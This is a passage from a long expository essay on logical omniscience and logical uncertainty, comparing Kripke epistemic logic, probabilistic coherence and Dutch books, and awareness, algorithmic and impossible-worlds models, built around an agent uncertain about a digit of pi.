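# Reasoning about unproven logical facts: modal logics of belief, probability and logical induction compared

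## The problem: knowing the premises without having drawn the conclusion

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth value follows from premises the agent already accepts. Someone who knows how to multiply but has not yet multiplied 4,817 by 392 is logically uncertain about the answer. The standard formal theories of belief cannot represent this uncertainty. Epistemic logic, which treats knowledge and belief as all-or-nothing, and probability theory, which grades belief from 0 to 1, both assume that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that she knows, or is certain of, every logical truth and every consequence of what she knows. Three families of theory try to describe agents without logical omniscience: modal logics with weaker rules for belief, versions of probability theory that allow for ignorance of logic, and logical induction, in which degrees of belief behave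 like prices on a market.

Suppose Alice accepts the axioms of arithmetic. She also has a short program that prints the digits of pi, and she understands why it works, but she has not run it. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", an example from *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). Alice has everything she needs to settle φ, but she has no idea whether it is true.

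Alice is also unsure how a coin landed if a friend has tossed it and covered it with a cup. That uncertainty is empirical, because heads and tails are both consistent with everything she accepts, and she can't find out which it is without looking. She doesn't need to observe anything to settle φ. She might read the digit off a screen, but she could also work it out with pencil and paper, given enough time. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, describes logical uncertainty as uncertainty about computations.

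Papers on logical uncertainty used to take the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as their example, and Garrabrant and colleagues open with it. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with the company's model Claude, and two groups of specialists in the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proof a day later. The episode still illustrates logical uncertainty, because the axioms of mathematics stayed the same and people had only derived more from them. But mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, so digits of pi and the primality of particular numbers are less likely to go out of date as examples than famous conjectures.

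Ignorance of what a theory entails also affects reasoning about the physical world. General relativity entails that the Sun deflects light, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the eclipse observations of 1919 to show how such a prediction supports a theory. The theory and the deflection can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. Because the theory implies the deflection, the combination of a true theory and no deflection is ruled out before any observation, leaving three for the calculation. A physicist who accepted the equations but had not yet derived the deflection could not rule out that combination, and she would not know that the observations had any bearing on the theory.

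### Belief as truth in every marked world

Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave epistemic logic the picture it still uses. To know something, on this picture, is to have information that excludes every possibility in which it is false. Logicians make the picture exact with a Kripke structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines by three ingredients:

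- a non-empty set W of possible worlds;
- a relation R, which marks, for each world w, the worlds that the agent cannot rule out when she is in w;
- a valuation V, which lists for each basic sentence the worlds where it is true.

"Not X" is true at a world when X is not true there, and "X and Y" is true when both X and Y are true there. □X means "the agent believes X", and it is true at a world w exactly when X is true at every world marked from w.

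In the encyclopedia's example, a woman called Zoe can hear her yard but not see it. The yard has a hen, which clucks all the time, and may have a dog, which never barks. Two basic sentences, "there is a hen" and "there is a dog", make four worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. Suppose "hen only" is the real world. The clucking lets Zoe rule out the two worlds without a hen, so "hen and dog" and "hen only" are the marked worlds. She knows there is a hen because both contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one contains a dog. The same two worlds are marked from either of them, so she also knows that she does not know whether there is a dog.

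Five principles about □ come up again and again in this literature. Each except K corresponds to a condition on the marking.

| Axiom | Formula | Reading | Condition on the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y) | If she believes an implication and its antecedent, she believes its consequent. | none |
| D | □X → ¬□¬X | She never believes both a sentence and its negation. | at least one world is marked from every world |
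| T | □X → X | What she believes is true. | every world is marked from itself |
| 4 | □X → □□X | If she believes something, she believes that she believes it. | if x is marked from w, and y from x, then y is marked from w |
| 5 | ¬□X → □¬□X | If she does not believe something, she believes that she does not. | if x and y are both marked from w, then y is marked from x |

Logicians also add the rule of necessitation: if X is a theorem, so is □X. This means that the agent believes every theorem. The rule applies only to theorems. If it applied to every true sentence, the agent would believe every truth.

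Axiom T separates knowledge from belief, because people can believe falsehoods but cannot know them. A common choice for belief is the system KD45, named after its axioms, and for knowledge the stronger S5, which adds T. The marking is simple in KD45 because the real world and every world marked from it have the same set of marked worlds. Axioms 4 and 5 concern introspection, meaning correct beliefs about what one does and does not believe. They have critics, including Hintikka, who accepted 4 but rejected 5.

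Alice's ignorance cannot be drawn this way. Suppose φ is true. For her to be ignorant of it, there must be a marked world where φ is false but the axioms of arithmetic, which she accepts, are true. The program's run up to the 87,653rd digit is a long but finite computation, and a sufficiently patient logician could write it out as a proof of φ from the axioms. φ is therefore true in every world where the axioms are true, so the world her ignorance requires does not exist.

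The same result follows from the axioms for □, without reference to worlds. Any proof uses only finitely many premises, so let α be the conjunction of the arithmetical axioms that this proof uses.

1. α → φ is a theorem of logic, because there is a proof of φ from α.
2. □(α → φ) is a theorem, by necessitation.
3. □(α → φ) → (□α → □φ) is an instance of K.
4. □α → □φ follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □α holds, because Alice accepts the axioms.
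6. Therefore □φ.

The same argument works for any premises α and any consequence φ. The general result is closure under consequence, which means that an agent who believes some premises believes everything that follows from them. (If Alice believes the premises one at a time, two applications of K to the tautology X → (Y → (X and Y)) combine any two of them into a conjunction, and repeating this adds further premises.) In the pi example, if φ is false, the same six lines with ¬φ in its place make her believe that the digit is not a 7, so she has the answer in either case without running the program.

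The derivation uses only K and necessitation, not the other four axioms. Dropping introspection, consistency or truth doesn't remove omniscience, because K and necessitation hold in every Kripke structure, whatever its marking.

Treating φ as a basic sentence with no internal structure, like "there is a hen", as the simplest language allows, does not solve the problem. A structure can then have one marked world where φ is true and another where it is false, which represents ignorance of φ. But this leaves out that φ is about arithmetic, so the structure cannot also represent that Alice accepts premises from which φ follows. If we add those premises back, the six lines apply again.

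Hintikka wrote in 1962 that we can't infer "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". The later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic describes how he treats someone who knows the axioms of a theory but denies a remote consequence of them. He calls her denial "indefensible" rather than inconsistent, because in ordinary life "inconsistent" suggests dishonesty or irrationality. He means that she would have to withdraw the denial if somebody walked her through the proof. So □φ describes what is implicit in Alice's knowledge, whether or not she can extract it.

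Few philosophers were happy with this. Critics objected that "indefensible" still implies fault, and that Alice has done nothing wrong. I think a second difficulty doesn't depend on the choice of word. A logic of implicit knowledge describes Alice the same way before and after she runs the program, so it leaves out the difference that needs describing.

Hintikka himself came to treat the problem as serious. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989), a reprint of a paper from the 1970s, he grants that the assumption of omniscience is "obviously mistaken" and that it seems a grave objection to the whole possible-worlds treatment. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) points out that closure under implication is only one form of the problem, since an agent whose beliefs are closed under logical equivalence, or under conjunction, is already idealized to some degree.

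### Degrees of belief

Perhaps the fault lies in treating belief as all-or-nothing. Alice has no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits, so a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of about 0.1 in φ looks right. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly say that a good reasoner with no fast way to guess the digits should give "the nth digit of pi is a 7" a probability of roughly 10% for large n.

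The laws of probability forbid it. Applied to sentences, they are these:

1. P(A) ≥ 0.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Credences that obey them are coherent. Suppose now that A implies B. Then A and ¬B cannot both be true, so by the third law P(A or ¬B) = P(A) + P(¬B). No probability is greater than 1, because P(X) and P(¬X) add up to 1 and neither is negative. So P(A) + P(¬B) ≤ 1. But P(¬B) is 1 − P(B), and substituting gives

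P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B.

In Alice's case, A is α and B is φ. She is certain of the axioms, so P(α) = 1. If φ is true, α implies it, so P(φ) = 1 as well. If φ is false, P(φ) = 0. Alice therefore cannot assign φ a probability of 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues make the point with a smaller premise. Given arithmetic, a true φ follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so Alice must be at least as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

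The inequality has an even stranger consequence, which the Alignment Forum entry works out for the question of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. If Alice gives each parity a credence of 0.5, one of the two contradicts arithmetic, and a contradiction implies every sentence, including "I will win a billion dollars". Her credence in winning a billion dollars must then be at least 0.5, so a bet on the digit looks as if it were worth half a billion dollars. As long as Alice keeps the inequality, an intermediate credence in a settled question distorts her credences about everything else.

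How much the second law requires of Alice depends on its wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes a version about tautologies, the truths of propositional logic, from stronger versions about all logical truths or all necessary truths. The weakest version lets Alice keep her 0.1, because "α implies φ" depends on quantifiers such as "every number" and so is not a tautology. But the same problem arises for tautologies. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is a tautology, so even the weakest version requires the student to be certain of it from the start. Surely it is not irrational for the student to begin unsure and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. The stronger versions require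 certainty about a class of sentences that no algorithm can recognise in general.

### The bet against Alice

The classic reason for accepting laws this strict is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In this argument, an agent's credence sets the price at which she will buy or sell a bet. If Alice's credence in A is 0.75, she will buy or sell for $75 a ticket worth $100 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose her money however things turn out. Suppose Alice also has a credence of 0.30 in ¬A. A bookie can then sell her a ticket on A for $75 and one on ¬A for $30. Exactly one of them pays, so she spends $105, gets back $100 and loses $5 whether or not A is true. A Dutch book can always be made against credences that violate the laws and, given suitable limits on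 which bets count, only against those.

Suppose Alice will buy or sell, at a price of 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. If φ is true and the bookie has run the program, he buys the ticket from her, she pays out a dollar, and she is 90 cents worse off. She loses in every possible world, because the digit is the same in all of them. In general, she loses 1 − P(φ) dollars when φ is true. If φ is false, he sells her the ticket and she loses her 10 cents. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, citing the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookie needs to know just one logical fact that the agent does not to guarantee a profit.

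It seems to matter a good deal, though, that the bookie needs to know it. Anyone who can add could take $5 from the agent with the prices of 0.75 and 0.30. Alice's prices on φ and ¬φ, 0.1 and 0.9, add up to 1, and a bookie as ignorant as she is would not know which side to bet on. Her loss is sure only in the sense that logic guarantees it, and nobody with only her knowledge could foresee it. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books, if "sure" meant "foreseeable", an agent could break the laws of probability without facing a sure loss. Ian Hacking based a reply on this in 1967, counting only the possibilities that the agent has not yet ruled out.

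The betting set-up also leads Alice to post a price that does not reflect how well her evidence supports φ. Suppose she has to post a price, and the bookie, who knows the digit, picks which side of the bet to take. With a price of 10 cents, she expects to lose 90 cents one time in ten and 10 cents the other nine, an average of 18 cents. With a price of zero, she expects to lose a dollar one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 10 cents. She therefore does better to post zero, the price that corresponds to complete certainty that φ is false, even though she is not certain of this and has no grounds to be.

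Some Bayesians, who defend the probabilistic account, answer that coherence is an ideal. It describes how credences would ideally fit together rather than what a person ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology sets out this defence at length, and it may well be right. But it gives Alice no guidance for the time before she runs the program, and a bounded agent spends most of its life in that situation.

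### What to ask of a model

A better model must first be able to represent an agent who knows the premises but hasn't drawn the conclusion they entail. Neither the Kripke structure nor the coherent probability function can do this.

A model could easily pass that test alone by letting Alice believe any set of sentences. But she sees immediately that 87,654 is not prime, because it is even, and if she believes two things together, she believes each of them. So the next question is whether the model has her make easy inferences like these without requiring her to make the hard ones. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* describes the whole problem as one of balance between idealization and the agent's logical abilities.

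We can also ask whether a model represents the process of thinking, including how each step changes the reasoner's state and how much computation it takes. Suppose Alice wants to know whether 87,653 is prime, and she divides it by the primes in order. The first eight, 2 through 19, don't divide it evenly, so she has learned eight facts but still doesn't know the answer. The ninth division shows that 87,653 is 23 × 3,811, so it isn't prime.

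The same example shows why a model might need probabilities as well as beliefs. About one in eleven whole numbers of this size is prime, so a credence of about 0.09 is sensible before Alice starts. Each failed division rules out some of the ways the number could be composite, so her credence should rise to about a half after the eighth division, then drop to zero after the ninth. In a model that records only what Alice has proved, the question of whether the number is prime is equally open before the first division and before the ninth. How confident should she be before she has a proof, and does a given model determine that confidence or merely allow it?

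The last question is whether Alice can have beliefs about her own beliefs. Axioms 4 and 5 automatically give an omniscient agent perfect introspection, but a bounded agent may have to work out what she believes, and may get it wrong. She still needs to be able to form such beliefs. If a friend offers Alice a bet on φ, she should run the program first, but she will see a reason to do so only if she correctly believes that she does not yet know the digit.

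## Modal logics in which belief is not closed under consequence

In a Kripke structure, Alice believes whatever is true in all her marked worlds, and the laws of logic hold in every one of those worlds. Anyone who wants to model her ignorance of φ has to give up one of these assumptions. Hintikka saw the choice in much this way in the 1970s. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out the four claims that Hintikka found to be jointly inconsistent:

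1. A person knows X exactly when X is true in every world that is possible for all she knows.
2. Someone can know X and not know Y, although X implies Y.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every logically possible world.
4. Every world that is possible for all someone knows is logically possible.

Hintikka had no doubt about the second claim. Jago supports it with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose first proof surely taught mathematicians something new. Hintikka therefore gave up the fourth claim and let Alice's marked worlds include some that are not really possible. Other logicians gave up the first claim. They either required more for belief than truth in the marked worlds or defined belief without using worlds.

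Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four models based on these two responses. They use a slightly simplified Kripke structure, in which the set of marked worlds is the same from every world and may be empty. Each model adds one component and changes the condition for □X. "Not" and "and" work as before in ordinary worlds.

| Model | What it adds | □X is true at an ordinary world w when |
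|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | a list C(w) of sentences for each world w | X is on the list C(w) |
| Awareness | a set A(w) of sentences for each world w | X is true at every marked world, and X is in A(w) |
| Algorithmic knowledge | an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to any sentence | the algorithm answers "Yes" to X |
| Impossible worlds | extra marked worlds, each with its own list of the sentences true there | X is true at every marked world, including the impossible ones |

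### The four models applied to Alice

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, so φ is true, and let α again be the axioms from which it follows. The syntactic model handles Alice simply, by including α on her list and leaving off both φ and ¬φ.

A bare list of Alice's beliefs doesn't show how she came to hold them. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, instead generates the list from a base set of beliefs and some rules of inference, which may be incomplete. The agent believes everything that the rules can derive from the base. If one of Alice's rules is that an even number greater than 2 is not prime, she correctly believes that 87,654 is not prime.

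Keeping φ off a list made in this way is harder, because the model puts no limit on the length of a derivation. Alice can perform every step of the program that prints the digits. If her rules include those steps, they can derive φ, and the model counts her as believing it before she has started the computation. The modeller can prevent this only by taking away a rule that she is able to use, even though she lacks time rather than rules.

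The same difficulty affects a recent successor to Konolige's model. Gutsche (2026), in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, gives each agent a function Cn, which takes any set of sentences to the set of everything the agent can infer from it. Cn has to meet three conditions:

- the agent can infer whatever she starts with;
- more premises never yield fewer conclusions;
- Cn(Cn(S)) = Cn(S), so a second round of inference adds nothing to the first.

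The third condition rules out an agent who stops after a hundred steps, because a second round would take her up to two hundred. Gutsche says the semantics would also work with arbitrary functions, and modelling Alice seems to require one.

Cn can model people who make only some kinds of inference. In one of Gutsche's examples, a shopper pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, and she spends €100 a year on purchases. She believes that the subscription saves her money, but she has never worked out that she pays €120 a year to save €100. In another example, a woman finds a certain restaurant cheap and is sure that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also believes that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, and that she will find expensive whatever Bob calls cheap. These beliefs contradict each other, but she may never notice, because she uses the first belief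 about Bob only to predict his opinions and the second only to interpret his recommendations. Konolige assumed that agents reason soundly, whereas Gutsche's functions may be unsound as well as incomplete. Gutsche also proves that Kripke structures describe exactly the agents whose deductive powers are complete, so they cannot model either woman.

The awareness model keeps the marked worlds and adds, for each world w, a set A(w) of the formulas the agent is aware of there. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, start from the idea that a person must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. She implicitly believes whatever is true in all the marked worlds, and she explicitly believes it if she is also aware of it. Alice's case needs only one marked world, the real world w, where α and φ are both true. A(w) contains α but not φ, so she explicitly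 believes α but does not explicitly believe φ.

"Aware" is an odd word here, because Alice understands φ and is wondering about it. If that were enough to put φ in A(w), she would believe φ at once, since φ is true in all her marked worlds. "Aware of φ" therefore has to mean something like "has worked out φ". Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, rejects the idea that explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness, and proposes a different semantics for the distinction. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) refines the notion of explicit knowledge, but its agents' explicit knowledge is still not closed under implication unless awareness is added to the premises. The logic is also built on S5, and the paper concedes that it does little about S5's excessive demands on introspection.

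Algorithmic knowledge comes from computer science. Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that in the standard model, the designer of a system ascribes knowledge to its agents without assuming that the agents compute it. In their alternative, an agent knows what her algorithm can establish. Suppose Alice's algorithm tries to divide a number by each prime up to 19 and then stops. It answers "Yes" to "87,654 is not prime" but "?" to "87,653 is not prime", because the smallest prime factor of 87,653 is 23. It also answers "?" to φ, because it has no method for computing the digits of pi.

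An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only to sentences that are true in all the marked worlds, and "No" only to sentences that are false in at least one. Answering "No" to a sentence X therefore means that the agent does not know X in the standard sense, which is a weaker claim than that X is false. If all of Alice's marked worlds obey arithmetic, φ is true in every one, so a sound algorithm can answer "Yes" or "?" to φ but never "No".

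In the impossible-worlds model, Alice has ten marked worlds, one for each digit that might be in the 87,653rd place. The axioms are true in all ten. The world where the digit is 7 is possible, and the other nine are impossible. Alice believes the axioms and that the digit is one of the ten, but she believes neither φ nor ¬φ. A sentence is true at an impossible world exactly when it is on that world's list, so the list could include "X and Y" without X.

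Hintikka wanted his impossible worlds to be more orderly than this, with inconsistencies too subtle for a competent reasoner to notice. He found suitable candidates in Veikko Rantala's urn models. An urn model treats the world as an urn of objects and each "every" or "some" in a sentence as a draw from it. Normally each object goes back before the next draw, but in an urn model the contents may change. For example, an urn might start with one red ball and one white ball, and the red ball might vanish after the second draw. "There is a red ball" is then true, because the first draw can produce it. "Whatever the first two draws are, a third draw can produce a red ball" is false. In ordinary logic, where the contents never change, the first sentence implies the second. Someone who never thinks more than two draws ahead can't tell this urn from a normal one, so she can believe the first sentence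 and not the second.

Jago concludes that the urn-model response to omniscience fails, like Hintikka's earlier one. One limitation is that urn models change only the quantifiers. "Not", "and" and "or" behave as usual, so every tautology is true in every urn model. Pettigrew's student would still have to believe Peirce's law before working through its truth table. Halpern and Pucella's lists avoid this limitation, but they have no structure unless the modeller supplies it.

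### Any set of beliefs has a model

Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem about how much these models can represent, taken from earlier work by Heinrich Wansing and by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. Let F be any finite set of sentences, and let G be any consistent set of sentences that do not mention belief. Then in each of the four models there is a structure with a world w where every sentence in G is true and the agent believes exactly the sentences in F.

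The proof starts with a single ordinary world w that makes G true, which exists because G is consistent. The rest depends on the model:

- Syntactic: let C(w) be F.
- Algorithmic knowledge: let the algorithm look up each sentence in F and answer "Yes" if it finds it there.
- Impossible worlds: mark one impossible world, and let F be the list of sentences true there.
- Awareness: mark no worlds at all, and let A(w) be F. Every sentence is then true "at every marked world", since there is no marked world where it could be false, and A(w) alone settles what the agent believes.

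F, the set of formulas the agent believes, could be Alice's modest beliefs before she runs her program, or it could be φ, ¬φ and "1 + 1 = 3". Three of the models also allow any infinite F, but the algorithmic model requires an algorithm that can decide whether a given formula is in F. No such algorithm exists for the theorems of arithmetic, so the algorithmic model cannot represent an agent who believes exactly those theorems.

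This freedom leaves no laws of belief. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only sentences true in all such structures are those that propositional logic guarantees when it treats each □X as a basic sentence with no internal structure. If propositional logic does not rule out a description of the world and of Alice's beliefs, then some row of a truth table makes that description true. Let F be the sentences she believes in that row, and let G be the facts about the world in that row. The previous theorem then supplies a structure in which the description is true.

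All five axioms from the Kripke structure therefore fail, each for a simple choice of F:

- K fails if Alice believes X → Y and X, and nothing else.
- D fails if she believes X and ¬X.
- T fails if she believes X and X is false.
- 4 fails if X is her only belief, because she does not believe that she believes it.
- 5 fails if she believes nothing, because she does not even believe that she lacks a given belief.

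Jago lists seven closure conditions that philosophers have discussed under the name of logical omniscience, and all seven can fail in models with impossible worlds. They range from closure under entailment, the strongest, down to the principle that whoever knows "X and Y" also knows X and knows Y. Alice ought to satisfy that last principle, but the model doesn't guarantee that she does. The modeller can add the principle, for instance by requiring that every impossible world with "X and Y" on its list also has X and Y on it. It is hard to know where to stop adding such principles, though, since long proofs consist of easy steps. Jens Christian Bjerring has argued that requiring impossible worlds to respect all the easy steps brings omniscience back.

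Deciding whether a sentence is true in all of the models is co-NP-complete, so it is no harder than deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology.

### What changes when one ordinary world must be possible

The proof for the awareness model used an agent who marks no worlds, and the proof for impossible worlds used an agent who marks only an impossible one. Neither agent regards any ordinary world as possible. In both models, an agent who believes both φ and ¬φ cannot mark an ordinary world, because everything the agent believes is true at every marked world, and no ordinary world makes both φ and ¬φ true. In the syntactic and algorithmic models, belief does not depend on which worlds, if any, are marked.

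Suppose now that Alice must mark at least one ordinary world, v. All her beliefs are true at v, so they have to fit inside the set of truths of a single ordinary world. Such a set is consistent and, in Halpern and Pucella's terminology, downward closed:

- if it contains "X and Y", it contains both X and Y;
- if it contains ¬¬X, it contains X;
- if it contains ¬(X and Y), it contains ¬X or ¬Y;
- if it contains □X, it contains X.

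The last condition holds because v is one of the marked worlds. The awareness model has no further requirements. For any F contained in a consistent, downward closed set, Halpern and Pucella build a structure with just two worlds, the real one and v, in which the agent believes exactly F. Under the corresponding axiom, Alice cannot believe every sentence in a group if propositional logic and axiom T together show that the sentences cannot all be true.

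So the requirement restores consistency but not closure. F must lie inside a downward closed set but need not be downward closed itself, so Alice can still believe "X and Y" without believing X. Gutsche's shopper is different because her beliefs contradict arithmetic, so she cannot mark any world where arithmetic holds.

Impossible worlds also restrict introspection, by imposing the law □□Y → □Y. If Alice believes that she believes Y, then □Y is true at v, so Y is true at every marked world. The same worlds are marked from the real world, so she does believe Y. The law can fail in the awareness model, because A(v) may contain Y while the set for the real world does not. Alice then wrongly believes that she believes Y.

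The same reasoning applies to beliefs that Alice lacks. If she believes that she does not believe Y, then ¬□Y is true at v, so Y is false at some marked world, and she does not believe Y. Halpern and Pucella's axiom for impossible worlds yields the first of these two laws but not the second, so it is too weak. With both laws, Alice is never wrong about what she believes, but she may still have no opinion about it, since axioms 4 and 5 still fail.

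If every ordinary world is marked, the real world is marked too, so everything Alice believes is true. In that case, the awareness and impossible-worlds models once again satisfy the same laws, which are propositional logic and axiom T.

### Not worked out, or still open

Two structures can give Alice the same beliefs and still describe her differently. In the awareness structure above, the digit is 7 in her only marked world. She does not believe φ because φ is missing from A(w), and nothing in the structure represents her thought that the digit might be 3. In the impossible-worlds structure, she regards all ten answers as open, and she does not believe φ because nine of her ten marked worlds make it false.

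Halpern and Pucella, using the example of a number that may or may not be prime, describe an awareness structure as the modeller's view of the situation and suggest that impossible worlds come closer to the agent's own view. A modeller who already knows the digit can describe Alice with one world and a note of what she has not computed. The two models also differ in what Alice knows about her ignorance. In both, she can believe that she does not know φ. To represent this, the modeller puts ¬□φ into A(w) in the awareness structure, and on the list of every impossible world in the other model. In the awareness structure, this belief amounts to knowing that she can't compute the answer. With impossible worlds, she also considers the rival answers possible.

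Either structure can be used to predict which sentences Alice will assert. But if she has to decide whether to bet on the digit, she needs the ten alternatives, because a structure whose only world makes φ true contains no alternative to weigh against φ. The difference between the structures becomes clearer once the worlds are assigned probabilities.

### Is ignorance closed under consequence?

So far, ignorance has simply meant lack of belief. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, by Ekaterina Kubyshkina and Mattia Petrolo, treats ignorance as a notion in its own right and distinguishes three kinds. Within an ordinary Kripke structure they are as follows:

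- An agent is *ignorant whether* X if X is true at one marked world and false at another.
- X is an *unknown truth* for her if it is true but false at some marked world.
- She is *disbelievingly ignorant* of X if X is true but false at every marked world other than the real one, as when she thinks her brother is in Rome and he isn't.

Omniscience is then defined by what an agent is *not* ignorant of. Kubyshkina and Petrolo test three principles in ordinary Kripke structures, without impossible worlds or awareness sets.

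| Principle | Ignorance whether | Unknown truth | Disbelieving ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If X implies Y and she is not ignorant of X, she is not ignorant of Y | fails | fails | fails |
| She is not ignorant of any logical truth | holds | holds | fails |
| If X and Y are equivalent, she is ignorant of both or of neither | holds | holds | holds |

The failures of closure for ignorance have little to do with bounded reasoning, although they make ordinary Kripke structures appear to escape much of the problem. Kubyshkina and Petrolo attribute them to the way each kind of ignorance is defined. Their counterexample to the first principle uses a contradiction, "p and not p", which implies every sentence q. Nobody is ignorant of whether the contradiction is true, because everybody knows that it is false, but knowing this does not help them determine whether q is true. Alice, by contrast, believes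 that α is true, so φ is true in all her marked worlds and she is not ignorant of whether φ is true.

The failure for disbelieving ignorance is odder. The counterexample has one world and no marked worlds, so every truth is trivially "false at every other marked world". For the same reason, an agent who marks only the real world counts as disbelieving every truth, even though she knows everything.

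Kubyshkina and Petrolo get rid of all three principles by adding topics. Each basic sentence has a topic, a compound sentence has the combined topic of its parts, and the agent grasps some topics and not others. An agent who does not grasp the topic of X is automatically ignorant whether X. They adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker about William III of England. The king was not ignorant whether England could avoid war with France. But he had no concept of nuclear war, so he was ignorant whether the following was true: England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot. The addition is a tautology, so the two claims are logically equivalent, and in an ordinary Kripke structure he would be ignorant of both or of neither. (For disbelieving ignorance the condition runs the other way, because nobody can disbelieve a claim that she does not grasp.)

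For ignorance whether and unknown truths, the remedy works only when the agent does not grasp the topic. In the new systems for these two kinds of ignorance, an agent who grasps a theorem's topic is still not ignorant of the theorem, and she treats equivalent sentences alike if she grasps the topics of both. Alice knows what digits are and what pi is. In both systems, she therefore knows that α implies φ, and neither system can represent her ignorance of the digit. She does not have disbelieving ignorance either, because she does not believe that the digit is something other than a 7.

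### Does any of this explain Alice's ignorance?

A critic could accept all the theorems and still object that the models only record what Alice fails to believe. Saying that the modeller left φ off her list does not explain why she does not believe φ. Halpern and Pucella largely accept this objection to the syntactic model, which they regard as merely a way of writing down what an agent knows. They say that the modeller must also explain where the awareness set, the algorithm or the impossible worlds come from in the other three models.

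Halpern and Pucella distinguish three reasons why people fall short of logical omniscience, and argue that the reason should decide the choice of model. Fagin and Halpern had already stressed in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988) that the problem has several sources.

When an agent lacks a concept, as William III did, the modeller needs to specify only which basic sentences the agent is unaware of. The agent is then unaware of exactly those sentences that contain at least one of them. This takes no more work than specifying an ordinary Kripke structure, and Halpern and Pucella note that the standard economic models of unawareness all fit the pattern. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song, 2022) leaves the modeller even less to choose, because it computes an agent's awareness directly from the beliefs stored in her memory. The awareness set is explanatory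 in these cases, but it does not explain Alice's ignorance, because she has every concept that φ contains.

The second source is lack of computing power. If the modeller knows which procedure the agent follows, algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice. Halpern and Pucella's example is Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's standard description of an eavesdropper in computer security. The eavesdropper can split a message into its parts and decrypt anything he has the key for, but he cannot break the encryption in any other way. His algorithm searches for a way to extract a given message from what he has intercepted. If one intercepted message contains the key to another, he knows the contents of both. Without the key, he knows only that he holds an encrypted message. An analyst can use the algorithm to work out what the eavesdropper will learn from a protocol before anyone runs it, which she could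 not do with a hand-written list of his beliefs. Sometimes the analyst doesn't know how an eavesdropper might break a code and cares only whether he has. Halpern and Pucella then recommend an awareness or syntactic structure.

Finally, the agent may have made a mistake in modeling the situation. People usually describe possible worlds by a condition rather than listing them, and a careless description can let in worlds that are not possible. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, the rules permit female students to play sports and forbid female faculty members to play. An agent who imagines every combination of attributes and then applies the rules will include a woman who is both a student and a faculty member. In that world, the woman is both permitted and not permitted to play. Anyone who knows how the agent built her model can predict that it will include this impossible world.

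Halpern and Pucella generalize this. The modeller starts with a set of candidate worlds, some of them inconsistent, and marks those that remain after a test discards the obviously impossible ones. With more resources, the test discards more worlds. For Alice, the candidates are ten worlds, one for each digit. A quick test keeps all ten, while a test that runs her program keeps only the one with a 7.

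The reply succeeds best with the eavesdropper, whose abilities the analyst can specify independently of what the eavesdropper turns out to know. It succeeds only in part for Alice, whose ignorance is computational. An algorithm with a limited budget explains why she doesn't believe φ, and the ten worlds describe what she takes to be open. The recipe connects the two, since the budget determines which worlds remain after the test. But it describes only her beliefs at the start and at the end. Her program runs through many steps in between, and none of the four models contains an operation that takes her from one state of belief to the next or measures the computation that step requires.

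## Modal logics that follow reasoning step by step

Logicians who set out to model the steps of a computation like Alice's were also responding to a problem with impossible worlds. If any list of sentences counts as a world, the model allows agents who cannot reason at all. Excluding every world that anyone could easily see to be impossible would rule out such agents. But Bjerring proved in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that, on a standard assumption about worlds, this excludes all the impossible worlds and makes Alice omniscient again.

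David Lewis had described the problem in a letter to the logician Graham Priest. Lewis found himself reasoning about subtly impossible situations but rejecting suppositions that led to blatantly impossible ones, and he admitted that he didn't understand the difference.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

Bjerring makes the distinction exact by counting steps. A competent agent knows everything she can infer from what she knows by applying one rule once. A set of sentences is *blatantly* inconsistent if producing a contradictory pair X and ¬X takes at most one application of a rule. Any other inconsistent set is *subtly* inconsistent. The set p, p → q, ¬q is blatantly inconsistent, because modus ponens (the rule that takes X and X → Y to Y) yields q. The set p, p → q, q → r, ¬r is only subtly inconsistent, because reaching a contradiction takes two applications.

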